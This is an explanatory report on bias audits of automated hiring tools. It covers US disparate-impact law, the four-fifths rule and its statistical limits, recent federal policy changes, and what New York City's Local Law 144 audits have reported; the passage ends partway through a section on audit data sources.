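# What bias audits of automated hiring tools have revealed

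## What a bias audit of a hiring tool is, and the law behind it

A bias audit of a hiring tool checks whether the tool's outcomes differ between demographic groups, such as women and men or Black and white applicants. The auditor takes a set of applicants the software has assessed, calculates the share of each group that it moved forward or scored highly, and compares those shares. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers to commission such an audit every year and publish a summary. Elsewhere, employers and software vendors mostly commission audits by choice, partly because rejected applicants can sue over a selection procedure that screens out one group far more often than another.

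US agencies settled on the method in 1978, with written tests and diploma requirements in mind, and auditors now apply it to algorithms with little change. It bears on a large part of all hiring, since over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, according to an estimate cited in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). People disagree about whether audits detect discrimination in these systems or mainly certify that an employer took a legal step, and the answer depends partly on the law from which the audits took their calculations.

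### How an application moves through the software

Suppose a woman applies for an analyst's job at a large company and starts by filling in an online questionnaire. It asks about her work history and includes a few screening questions, such as whether she has the right to work in the country or holds a particular licence. The employer can set the system to immediately reject anyone who gives a disqualifying answer, without a person looking at the individual case.

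Her résumé then goes into an applicant tracking system, the database in which an employer stores and sorts applications. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues) cites an industry report that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use one. These systems often include résumé matching software, which picks out job titles, skills and dates, compares them with the job description, and ranks applicants by how well they fit. A recruiter who starts at the top of the list may never see the lowest-ranked applicants.

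A newer product, the language-model screener, does the same task using a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model reads the application as running text, together with the job description and the employer's instructions, and returns a score, a ranking, a summary or a recommendation to reject. People can inspect the terms behind a simple match score, but a language model processes everything on the page, including the applicant's name unless the vendor removes it first.

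If the applicant gets past this sorting, the employer may ask her to record a video interview, in which she answers set questions and software scores her answers. HireVue is the best-known vendor, and Bommasani and colleagues report that over 60% of the Fortune 100 used its algorithms as of May 2023. The employer may instead ask her to play online games. At pymetrics, the vendor whose records Bommasani and colleagues obtained, applicants play 12 or 16 games that yield measures of traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model scores each new applicant from 0 to 1, and the system recommends her to the employer if her score is above 0.5.

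The employer formally makes the decision, but the average position in the pymetrics data drew 2,404 applications, too many for people to read, and the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications on average. Bommasani and colleagues therefore treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection, which is reasonable for high-volume hiring but less so elsewhere. Some pymetrics clients saw applicants in three or five tiers instead of two. Earlier research on smaller applicant pools, which they cite, found that recruiters still shortlisted people from the bottom half of a ranking between 18% and 31% of the time.

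Applicants can thus be rejected without human review at several stages, because of a disqualifying answer, a low ranking, or a score below a cutoff. An audit of one tool covers only the stage where that tool is used.

### Disparate treatment and adverse impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work, forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces it against private employers. Courts have recognised two ways an employer can break it.

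Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait, as when a recruiter throws away women's applications for a warehouse job. Adverse impact, also called disparate impact, occurs when a neutral-looking procedure selects one group at a substantially lower rate, regardless of intent. Parsons Behle & Latimer's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a rule that employees must be able to lift 100 pounds. The rule may exclude many more women than men, and it is lawful only if business necessity justifies it. An employer can probably justify it for a job moving heavy freight but cannot justify it for a desk job.

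Hiring software can produce either disparate treatment or disparate impact. Deleting race and sex from the data guards against the most obvious disparate treatment, but a model can still rely on other variables that act as proxies for them. Scores on a set of online games, for example, can differ by race even if nothing in the games mentions race, so auditors look at outcomes.

The focus on outcomes in US employment discrimination law comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971. The power company required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disqualified Black applicants and employees at a higher rate. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the requirements were still unlawful because Congress had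 aimed the Civil Rights Act at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department memorandum, retells this history to argue against the doctrine that grew out of it. But it acknowledges in a footnote that Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs by race and that the company introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect, both of which help explain the ruling.

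In 1978 the EEOC, the Departments of Labor and Justice, and the Civil Service Commission turned the ruling into practical instructions called the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines, using a selection procedure that has an adverse impact counts as discrimination unless the employer has validated the procedure with evidence that it measures or predicts job performance. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it falls below four-fifths, or 80%, of the most successful group's rate. Employers should make this comparison separately for each job, even if they use one tool to hire both analysts and warehouse staff, because an overall figure can hide a gap in one of the jobs.

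### Calculating the impact ratio

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Gerchick and colleagues illustrate it with 100 men and 100 women applying for the same role. The tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The men's impact ratio is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, and the women's is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. A ratio of 0.8 is exactly at the threshold of the four-fifths rule and does not breach it. If only 39 women advanced, the ratio would be 0.78, which would breach the rule.

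Some tools only score applicants and leave the employer to set the cutoff. For these, auditors in New York calculate the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants in the audit (the scoring rate), then divide these rates in the same way.

The calculation uses only who applied, which group each applicant belongs to and what the tool did with them, so it doesn't measure whether the tool picks good workers. Software that chose applicants at random would tend to have a ratio close to 1 in any large pool, while a sound test of a skill that is less common among one group of applicants could have a ratio well below 0.8. The EEOC has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb", and when there are few applicants a ratio can land above or below 0.8 by chance, so a low ratio is a reason to look further.

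### What happens after a low ratio

Congress wrote adverse-impact claims into Title VII in 1991, and a claim that gets as far as trial now has three steps:

1. The applicant must demonstrate that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer manages that, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

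Suppose a game-based test for the analyst's job advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.6. If the rejected women sue, they must show that the games caused the gap, not another part of the hiring process. The company might answer with a study in which people with higher game scores later did better work. The women might reply that dropping one of the games would halve the gap and predict performance just as well. A judge may rule for either side on this evidence, so the ratio alone does not decide the case.

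In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court required claimants to identify the specific practice behind a statistical gap and left them with the burden of persuasion once the employer had offered a business reason for the practice. In 1991 Congress shifted that burden to the employer but kept the requirement to identify the practice. This requirement is hard for applicants screened by software to meet, because a person who receives a form rejection seldom knows which tool, if any, produced it.

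Employers normally defend themselves with a validation study, which the Guidelines require when a procedure produces adverse impact, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis. The study can use data to show that scores predict important parts of work behaviour (criterion-related validity), or it can show that the test's content represents important aspects of the job (content validity) or that the test measures a characteristic that matters for success in the job (construct validity). The work is laborious. The Office of Legal Counsel counted 34 "essential" documentation requirements for criterion-related validity, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity.

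An employer whose hiring procedure shows no adverse impact does not have to show that the tool works. A good impact ratio therefore benefits the employer beyond publicity, and it gives whoever prepares the figures a motive to arrive at a ratio above 0.8.

An employer that finds a low ratio also cannot simply correct the results by race. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded a firefighter promotion exam on which white candidates had outscored others, because it feared an adverse-impact claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for expecting to lose such a claim. For employers who want to act on an audit, changing the tool before its next use is legally safer than revising scores it has already produced.

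### The federal retreat, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 the EEOC published guidance that applied the 1978 framework to software, algorithms and artificial intelligence. The agency said that a tool that scores or ranks applicants can be a selection procedure, that employers could use the four-fifths rule as a first check, and that they could be liable for a tool even if an outside vendor had designed it. The guidance interpreted existing law and created no new duties. The EEOC removed it from its website in January 2025, after the change of administration. Burrows (2026), who chaired the agency when the guidance was published, still defends the approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She writes that the test for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

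In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). A president cannot repeal Title VII but can direct how federal agencies use it. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that the EEOC decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact. On June 4, 2026 the agency adopted a new National Enforcement Plan. According to Colosimo's *EEOC Revises National Enforcement Plan*, it gives such claims low priority and shifts the agency's focus to intentional discrimination, with corporate diversity programmes as named targets. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that employers were using more AI tools that can contain "inherent biases".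 The law firm Littler (2026) counted about 97 EEOC lawsuits on substantive issues of every kind in the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2026, close to the previous year's number and part of a downward trend.

Five days after the enforcement plan came the Justice Department memorandum. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, had asked the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC applied them. On June 9, 2026 the Office answered that they were not. Its central argument is that almost every hiring requirement affects some group more than another, so that employers who fear liability will manage their numbers by race, and that the government may not push them into doing so. The Office would keep the three legal steps but make each far easier for employers:

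| Step | The Office's reading in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Adverse impact | The applicant must show, from the first pleading onwards, that the specific practice caused the gap |
| Job-relatedness | Aptitude tests, background checks and similar procedures are presumptively job-related; only irrational or arbitrary practices fail |
| Alternative | The applicant must prove that another practice would work equally well, with cost and other burdens taken into account |

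On this reading, a vendor of hiring games would rarely need a validation study, and a ratio of 0.6 would seldom lead to liability. Statistics would play a smaller role, as one piece of evidence from which a court might infer intentional discrimination. The Office did not address age discrimination because a different statute governs it, and this omission matters in some of the lawsuits over hiring software.

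*Griggs* itself weakens the Office's argument that disparate impact is a device to "smoke out" hidden intent, because the justices in 1971 imposed liability where the lower courts had found no such intent. The Office replies that the risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power was still serious, and it relies on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 voting-rights decision in which the Supreme Court required circumstances that give rise to a strong inference of intentional discrimination. It is unknown whether the Court would extend that reasoning to employment. Crowell & Moring point out that the memorandum does not have the force of law. Employers can still lose adverse-impact cases, though they will probably borrow its arguments. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*, the memorandum does make it harder for the EEOC to sue on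 workers' behalf. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders called the opinion a risk to employers.

The agencies that wrote the Uniform Guidelines are now dropping them one at a time. The Office of Personnel Management, which succeeded the Civil Service Commission, removed references to them from its hiring regulations in July 2026 but kept the requirement that federal hiring practices be job-related. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations*, effective October 26, 2026, covers the department's copy of the Guidelines for federal contractors, the copy that Bommasani and colleagues cite for job-by-job analysis.

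The EEOC's copy matters most for private employers and has lasted longest. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that, as of July, the agency planned to issue the final rescission in November 2026, without public comment, and have it take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC had sent the rescission to the White House for review by October. News coverage up to early December shows no final rule, so the 1978 text appears to still be in force at the agency, though the agency has stopped investigating on the theory behind it.

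Two further proposals concern the data that audits need. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the EEO-1 form, on which larger employers have reported their workforce by sex, race and ethnicity since 1966 (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The form covers employees, not applicants, but New York City's law uses its categories. Another proposal on the agency's agenda would end the duty to keep records that allow selection procedures to be analysed by race, sex and ethnicity. Without such records an employer cannot calculate an impact ratio from its real applicants. The EEOC also voted in October to withdraw specific advice about adverse impact, its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

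None of this changes Title VII. Rejected applicants can still bring adverse-impact claims themselves, and state agencies can still enforce the law. According to the National Law Review analysis, employers could lose the accepted method of proving their defence, because courts have long treated validation under the Guidelines as the standard way to show business necessity. Courts may continue to do so after the rescission. Several states and cities are moving in the opposite direction by applying their own disparate-impact standards and, in some cases, requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools.

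## What the four-fifths rule can and cannot detect

New York City's audit law, the best known, takes the impact ratio from federal practice but sets no passing mark. As Gerchick and colleagues point out, an employer can publish any ratio, however low, and still comply. Readers of the audits therefore apply the 0.8 threshold themselves. The meaning of a ratio above or below 0.8 depends on how many people applied, what share of them the tool advanced and, for tools that give scores, where the employer sets the cutoff.

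### Small pools and large ones

Take again the 100 men and 100 women of whom a tool advances 50 and 40. A tool that treated both groups identically would still rarely advance exactly the same number of each, just as two people who each toss a coin 100 times rarely get the same number of heads. A significance test estimates how often luck alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one. Bommasani and colleagues used a standard test for comparing two rates, the two-sample z-test, alongside the ratio:

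z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. The denominator is the typical size of a gap that arises by luck, so z is the observed gap as a multiple of that size. By convention, a z of 1.96 or more counts as statistically significant, because a fair tool would produce a gap that large, in either direction, only about 5% of the time.

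For the 50 men and 40 women, p is 0.45, the denominator is 0.070, and z is 0.10 / 0.070, or about 1.4. Luck could easily explain the gap. With 39 women, just few enough to breach the four-fifths rule, z would still be only 1.6. It reaches 1.96 when the number of women falls to 36, a ratio of 0.72. With other numbers of applicants, the two measures can come apart much further:

| Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio | z |
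|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.33 | 1.8 |
| 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.80 | 1.4 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 10,000 | 0.90 | 7.1 |
| 500,000 of 1,000,000 | 498,000 of 1,000,000 | 0.996 | 2.8 |

With 10,000 applicants in each group, the ratio of 0.90 is well above the four-fifths threshold. But chance would almost never produce a gap this large, and the tool advanced 500 fewer women than it would have at the men's rate. The last row shows the weakness of the z-test. In a large enough pool, a gap of 0.2 percentage points is statistically significant, though few people would think it justified a lawsuit.

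With small applicant pools, a tool can also fail the four-fifths rule by chance. If each of 30 men and 30 women has a 50% chance of being selected, one group's selection rate will be less than 80% of the other's more than a third of the time.

The agencies that wrote the rule foresaw both problems. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a smaller gap may be adverse impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not be if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. Bommasani and colleagues similarly count a job as showing adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96. Their standard is cautious, since a tool that advanced 5,000 men and 4,500 women would pass it. Readers can work out z from an audit that reports the number of applicants in each group, but not from the ratio alone.

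### The share of applicants who pass

Suppose a screening question lets through 98% of white applicants and 92% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.92 / 0.98 = 0.94, well above the rule's threshold of 0.80. But the question eliminates 8% of Black applicants and 2% of white applicants, so Black applicants are four times as likely to be rejected at this step. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the difference would be statistically significant, with a z-score above 6.

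The four-fifths rule compares groups' selection rates, so a disparity can look mild when nearly everyone passes. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) point out in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that comparing rejection rates instead gives a different ratio from the same data. The rule allows a group's selection rate to fall short of the best group's by up to a fifth, which is almost 20 percentage points when the best group passes at 98%, 10 points at 50%, and one point at 5%. At very low rates, a small difference can fail the rule. Selecting 20 of 1,000 men and 15 of 1,000 women gives a ratio of 0.75, although the difference is only five people and is not statistically significant (z = 0.9). The same arithmetic applies when experiments on language models compare callback rates using the 0.8 threshold.

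High pass rates are common at the early screening stages, and small shortfalls there compound. If an applicant must get past three tools in a row and each has a selection-rate ratio of 0.9 for the same group, each tool would pass its own audit, but the ratio for the whole process would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73, which is below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8.

Courts have more freedom than auditors here. Watkins and colleagues report that judges give significance tests more weight than the four-fifths rule, mainly because the tests are more consistent. In *Jones v. City of Boston*, a dispute over a police drug test that nearly everyone passed, a federal appeals court declined to require a gap of any particular size. Other judges have relied on the four-fifths rule, so a claim based on the same figures can succeed in one court and fail in another.

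### Scoring tools and the median

For tools that only score applicants, the New York department that wrote the audit rules first proposed comparing groups' average scores, but later settled on comparing the share of each group that scored above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) criticise both methods in *Local Law 144*. They worked at Holistic AI, a London company that later became one of the most frequent auditors under the law.

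A ratio of average scores leaves out important information. If men average 70 and women 60, the ratio is 0.86 no matter how the high scores are distributed between them. The ratio also depends on the scale. Adding 100 points to everyone's score raises it to 0.94 without changing the order of the applicants.

The median method avoids the problem of scale but examines only one cutoff. One of the examples that Filippi and colleagues construct has two groups with the same average but a different spread. Imagine that 1,000 men and 1,000 women take a game-based test and that both groups average 50 points. The women's scores cluster around the middle, with a standard deviation of 6, while the men's have a standard deviation of 14, so men fill both the top and the bottom of the list. If the scores follow a bell curve, the outcome depends on how many people the employer wants:

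| Employer advances | Women | Men | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 90% | 983 | 817 | 0.83 (men) |
| Top 50% | 500 | 500 | 1.00 |
| Top 25% | 163 | 337 | 0.48 (women) |
| Top 10% | 17 | 183 | 0.09 (women) |

An audit under New York's rules would report only the second row, which shows a perfect result. The rows near the bottom of the table apply to an employer with thousands of applicants and a few interview slots, and there the tool shuts out nearly all the women. Gerchick and colleagues call the median an unrealistic choice for this reason and want auditors to report disparities across the whole range of scores.

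Filippi and colleagues propose two ways to do so. Both start by moving the cutoff from the lowest score to the highest and calculating the impact ratio at every point. If rᵢ(q) is the ratio for group i when the employer rejects the lowest-scoring share q of all applicants, then:

- AucDI = ∫₀¹ rᵢ(q) dq, the group's average ratio over all cutoffs;
- PfDI = the share of cutoffs q at which rᵢ(q) is at least 0.8.

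Both measures run from 0 to 1. For the women in the example, AucDI is about 0.74 and PfDI is about 0.61, so both would fall short if the auditor kept 0.8 as the passing mark. Filippi and colleagues keep it, though they concede that there is no perfect way to choose a passing mark.

The basic versions of both measures give every cutoff equal weight. A tool that treated two groups alike except among the top tenth of applicants would therefore score at least 0.9 on both, and employers who interview only that tenth would not learn of the problem from the audit. An auditor can put more weight on the cutoffs that employers are likely to use. Filippi and colleagues also say that when the cutoff is known, auditors should calculate the ordinary ratio at that cutoff instead. The most useful way to improve an audit of a scoring tool would therefore be to find out which cutoffs its users apply.

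Filippi and colleagues also had real scores for 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that rated people from 0 to 100 and used 50 as its cutoff. For each of the ten models the company had trained, they compared the ratio at the median with the ratio at the actual cutoff, by sex and by ethnicity, which made 20 comparisons. In four of them, only one of the two ratios fell below 0.8 for some group, and in three of those four it was the ratio at the cutoff. One model gave candidates of two or more ethnicities a ratio of 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at the cutoff. In another case, the two ratios for Black candidates were close, at 0.800 and 0.786. The ratio of averages stayed above 0.8 for every group in all four.

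Agreement in 16 cases out of 20 is better than the invented examples suggest. But a median-based measure probably performs best when the cutoff is in the middle of the scale, and Filippi and colleagues had not expected the two to differ much. They found no data on employers who take only the highest scorers, where theory predicts the largest errors.

### Many jobs, many groups

Auditors who check more cutoffs, jobs and groups find more discrimination but also more false alarms. With a z cutoff of 1.96, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so an auditor who tested 1,000 jobs screened by a perfectly fair tool could expect about 50 to fail. New York requires ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, which makes up to 23 groups for a single tool with two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories. Comparing each group with the one that has the highest selection rate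 adds to the problem. Among seven groups with the same true selection rate, one will have the highest observed rate by luck, and the others will look worse beside it.

Bommasani and colleagues handled this with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits false alarms to a small share of all alarms. It uses p-values, the probability that luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one; a z of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05. The auditor lists the m jobs from the smallest p-value to the largest and compares the first p-value with a limit of 0.05 × 1/m, the second with a limit of 0.05 × 2/m, and so on. She then flags the last job whose p-value is within its limit and all the jobs before it.

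Suppose five jobs have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30. Without a correction, the first four would count as significant. The corrected limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the fourth job misses its limit and the auditor flags only the first three. On average, at most 5% of the jobs flagged this way should be false alarms.

The correction made a large difference in the pymetrics data, where Bommasani and colleagues tested each job separately:

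| Group | Jobs showing adverse impact, uncorrected | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 1.9% | 0.5% |

Most of the flags for Black and Asian applicants remain after the correction, so chance is unlikely to explain them. Nearly all the flags for Hispanic applicants disappear because the gaps were too small, or the applicants too few, to distinguish the results from chance, which does not clear those jobs. Bommasani and colleagues add that the uncorrected figures may be equally relevant to enforcing the law, since the EEOC can pick out individual employers to investigate. The same reasoning applies to a rejected applicant who sues over one job, since that applicant has made one comparison rather than hundreds.

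### From rule of thumb to definition of fairness

Software developers often skip these complications and treat 0.8 as the boundary between fair and unfair. Watkins and colleagues trace this habit to a series of small changes in wording. The 1978 rule covers only what federal agencies will generally regard as evidence, and only in employment. *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*, a 2015 computer-science paper by Feldman and colleagues, instead gave a definition for any yes-or-no decision, under which a data set "has disparate impact" if the ratio is 0.8 or less.

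The formula also used the majority group as the baseline instead of the group with the highest rate, which can change the result. In one model that Filippi and colleagues examined, Asian candidates had the highest scoring rate, and the ratio of Black candidates' rate to theirs was 0.72. Measured against white candidates, the ratio would have been 0.82, and the model would have passed.

Before a court considers the employer's defence, it must decide whom to compare and then choose a suitable statistical test. It uses the ratio of two rates only at this opening stage, if at all. Watkins and colleagues give the example of women who want to be firefighters in Brooklyn, for whom the right comparison might be with the population of Brooklyn or with that of all New York City. Claimants have lost cases by choosing too broad a population.

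Free software has nevertheless spread the shortcut. Watkins and colleagues surveyed seven packages and commercial products for checking algorithms, whose free versions had been downloaded more than 600,000 times in total by February 2022. Six suggested an 80% threshold. The documentation for one of them, Aequitas, classed any disparity between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair and applied that range to error rates as well, which the 1978 rule does not mention. The package that pymetrics published described 0.8 as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019), a British analysis of hiring systems, likewise describes a pymetrics ratio above 0.80 as meeting the EEOC's legal requirements. The seventh product, Microsoft's Fairlearn, offered no threshold, but Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who had looked for one there,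 found none, and used the 0.8 from IBM's package.

Watkins and colleagues worry that developers who accept the shortcut will treat discrimination as a problem they can solve by adjusting the data until the ratio passes. Several packages include a tool for this. An employer that used it could pass an audit without asking whether its test measures anything the job requires. If the employer adjusted results by race, it might also face a disparate treatment claim, as New Haven did.

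This is a strong argument against treating 0.8 as a definition, but a weaker one against using it to decide where to investigate. Watkins and colleagues deliberately set aside regulators' use of the rule and acknowledge that agencies short of resources rely on it. An inspector needs only four counts and a calculator to compare two groups. According to the statement of purpose in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), the agencies adopted the Guidelines to have one set of principles for all employers, including the federal government. A common threshold lets an outsider compare a bank with a warehouse. It also makes it harder for a company's hired expert to make a gap disappear by choosing a particular test or reference population.

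However, a four-fifths result is only as hard to dispute as the counts behind it. Vendors and employers can influence those counts by choosing which months to include or by pooling several jobs, and the counts are often incomplete because many applicants do not state their race. Gerchick and colleagues cite research on "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors select the data or models that give the most flattering figures. A fixed formula does not prevent this, and a well-known passing mark gives auditors a target.

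### Validity, cause and alternatives

An impact ratio leaves out job performance, so it can be perfect even when a tool is much worse at identifying capable women than capable men. Suppose that 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women could do the job well, and that a tool advances 40 men and 40 women, for a ratio of 1. If those advanced include 36 of the capable men but only 20 of the capable women, a capable man has a 90% chance of advancing and a capable woman has a 50% chance. Detecting this requires a record of who was capable, which Filippi and colleagues assume auditors do not have. A validation study can supply part of that record by tracking how the people hired perform, but the employer never observes the work of those it rejected. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports that the Office of Legal Counsel called the Guidelines' process for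 such studies "incomprehensible".

A ratio also does not identify the cause of a gap. An employer that advertises widely to attract women may draw more applications from beginners, which will lower the women's selection rate even if the tool is sound. If an employer is known for treating women badly, only the most determined and best-qualified women may apply, and its ratio will look excellent. The Guidelines mention both recruitment that makes the pool unusual and conduct that discourages people from applying. To learn whether the tool itself responds to sex or race, a researcher has to change only that signal and hold the rest of the application constant, which historical hiring data rarely allow.

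Finding out whether a less discriminatory tool would work equally well requires a second tool for comparison. According to Watkins and colleagues, lending regulators may ask a bank for evidence that its model is the least discriminatory one that would serve its purpose. A vendor of hiring software could run the same comparison by training several models on the same data and recording the accuracy and impact ratios of each. Rejected applicants can't run this comparison themselves because the vendor holds the data and the models.

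## What New York City's published audits report

Vendors normally keep their data private, but since July 2023 New York City has required employers to publish a summary of how their hiring tools treat different groups. The summaries cover millions of real applications, though their methods vary so much that a reader can seldom tell what a ratio means for a particular employer.

### What the law requires

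Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in November 2021, covers "automated employment decision tools" (AEDTs). The law defines these as software whose score, classification or recommendation substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion. The rules implementing the law narrow this to tools whose output an employer relies on alone, weights more heavily than any other criterion, or uses to overrule other conclusions, including those made by people.

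An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must have no financial stake in the vendor or the employer. Under the rules, reprinted in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), the audit must contain at least:

- the selection rate or scoring rate of each group;
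- impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined;
- the number of people the tool assessed whose sex or race is unknown.

The employer must post a summary on the jobs section of its website, with the number of applicants in each group, the source of the data and the date it began using the tool.

The law sets no minimum ratio for a published audit. One of the sample audits in the rules, for a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", includes ratios of 0.58 for white applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. The second figure comes from only 12 women, three of whom scored above the median. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, confirms in its answers to common questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that employers need not act on a bad result but must still obey other laws against discrimination.

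The rules also give auditors a wide choice of data. Auditors should use historical data from real use of the tool, and they may pool the records of several employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records, however few, or if it has never used the tool. According to DCWP, the employers in the pool may have been hiring for different types of jobs, whereas the federal Guidelines call for a separate comparison for each job.

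If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The city has set no standard for statistical significance or test data quality, but the summary must explain why the auditor did not use historical data and how the test data was generated and obtained. Auditors may omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must still publish the group's size and rate. They may not guess an applicant's race or sex from other information. This prevents wrong guesses but leaves out of the calculation any applicants who skip the demographic questions.

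### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues know of no public collection of the city's audits, so they spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports from 31 organisations. One report can cover several tools or jobs, and they counted each combination as a separate audit, which gave 116. No newer count appears to exist. *Applied and Filtered*, a study of Barcelona's public employment agency published in August 2026, still uses the figure of 116.

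Of these audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues also split each audit's results into separate sets by sex, by race, and by the two combined. Of these sets, 23% included a ratio below 0.8. None of the low ratios came from a comparison of men and women alone. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths of the rate for a group of white applicants. In the other 59%, the group with the low rate and the group it was compared with both varied, with no clear pattern.

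In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was low enough to generally count as evidence of adverse impact under the 1978 rule of thumb. Some of these low ratios probably reflect chance, because dividing applicants by both race and sex produces small groups. The 53% figure does not account for statistical significance.

The count leaves out two tools from HackerRank, which sells coding tests, because being "selected" by them counts against the applicant. If one of them, which looks for plagiarism, flagged 10% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, the standard formula would give Black applicants a ratio of 1 and white applicants a ratio of 0.5, so the group flagged more often would appear favoured.

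### Why another study found almost no low ratios

An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), gives a much more favourable impression. It covers 13 distinct audit reports collected in the law's first months, which contain 386 impact ratios. Few of these were below 0.8. The paper puts the share above 0.8 at 96%, but its count of nine ratios below 0.8 would make it nearly 98%.

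The two studies used different samples, but much of the contrast comes from what they counted. A full audit has up to 23 ratios, and the top group in each of its three tables has a ratio of 1 by definition, which leaves 20 that can fall short. If each of the 20 had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, the share of audits with at least one low ratio would be:

1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.56

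So 96% of ratios could be above the threshold while 56% of audits contained at least one below it. A tool that disadvantages Black men often disadvantages Black women too, so low ratios are concentrated in fewer audits than this calculation assumes. Still, the two headline figures could describe much the same set of tools.

Both ways of counting can mislead. Counting ratios makes tools look better, because every table contributes a guaranteed 1 and the comparisons by sex, which rarely fail, dilute the others. Counting audits makes tools look worse, because an audit that examines more groups is more likely to include a low ratio by chance. The two counts are also easy to confuse. Even Wright and colleagues at one point describe the 96% as a share of audit reports, and *Applied and Filtered* repeats that description.

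Published audits may also show better results than unpublished ones. In interviews for a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditing firms said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, but they could not determine why. Employers have a reason to withhold bad results, because publishing them could help rejected applicants sue.

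In the 13 reports, auditors also omitted 20% of the ratios under the 2% exclusion, mostly those for Indigenous groups. One audit, by Holistic AI for the property company Lendlease, gave no impact ratios by race.

### Invented scores and borrowed results

Three-quarters of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used historical data and 16% used test data. For the other 9%, they could not tell which.

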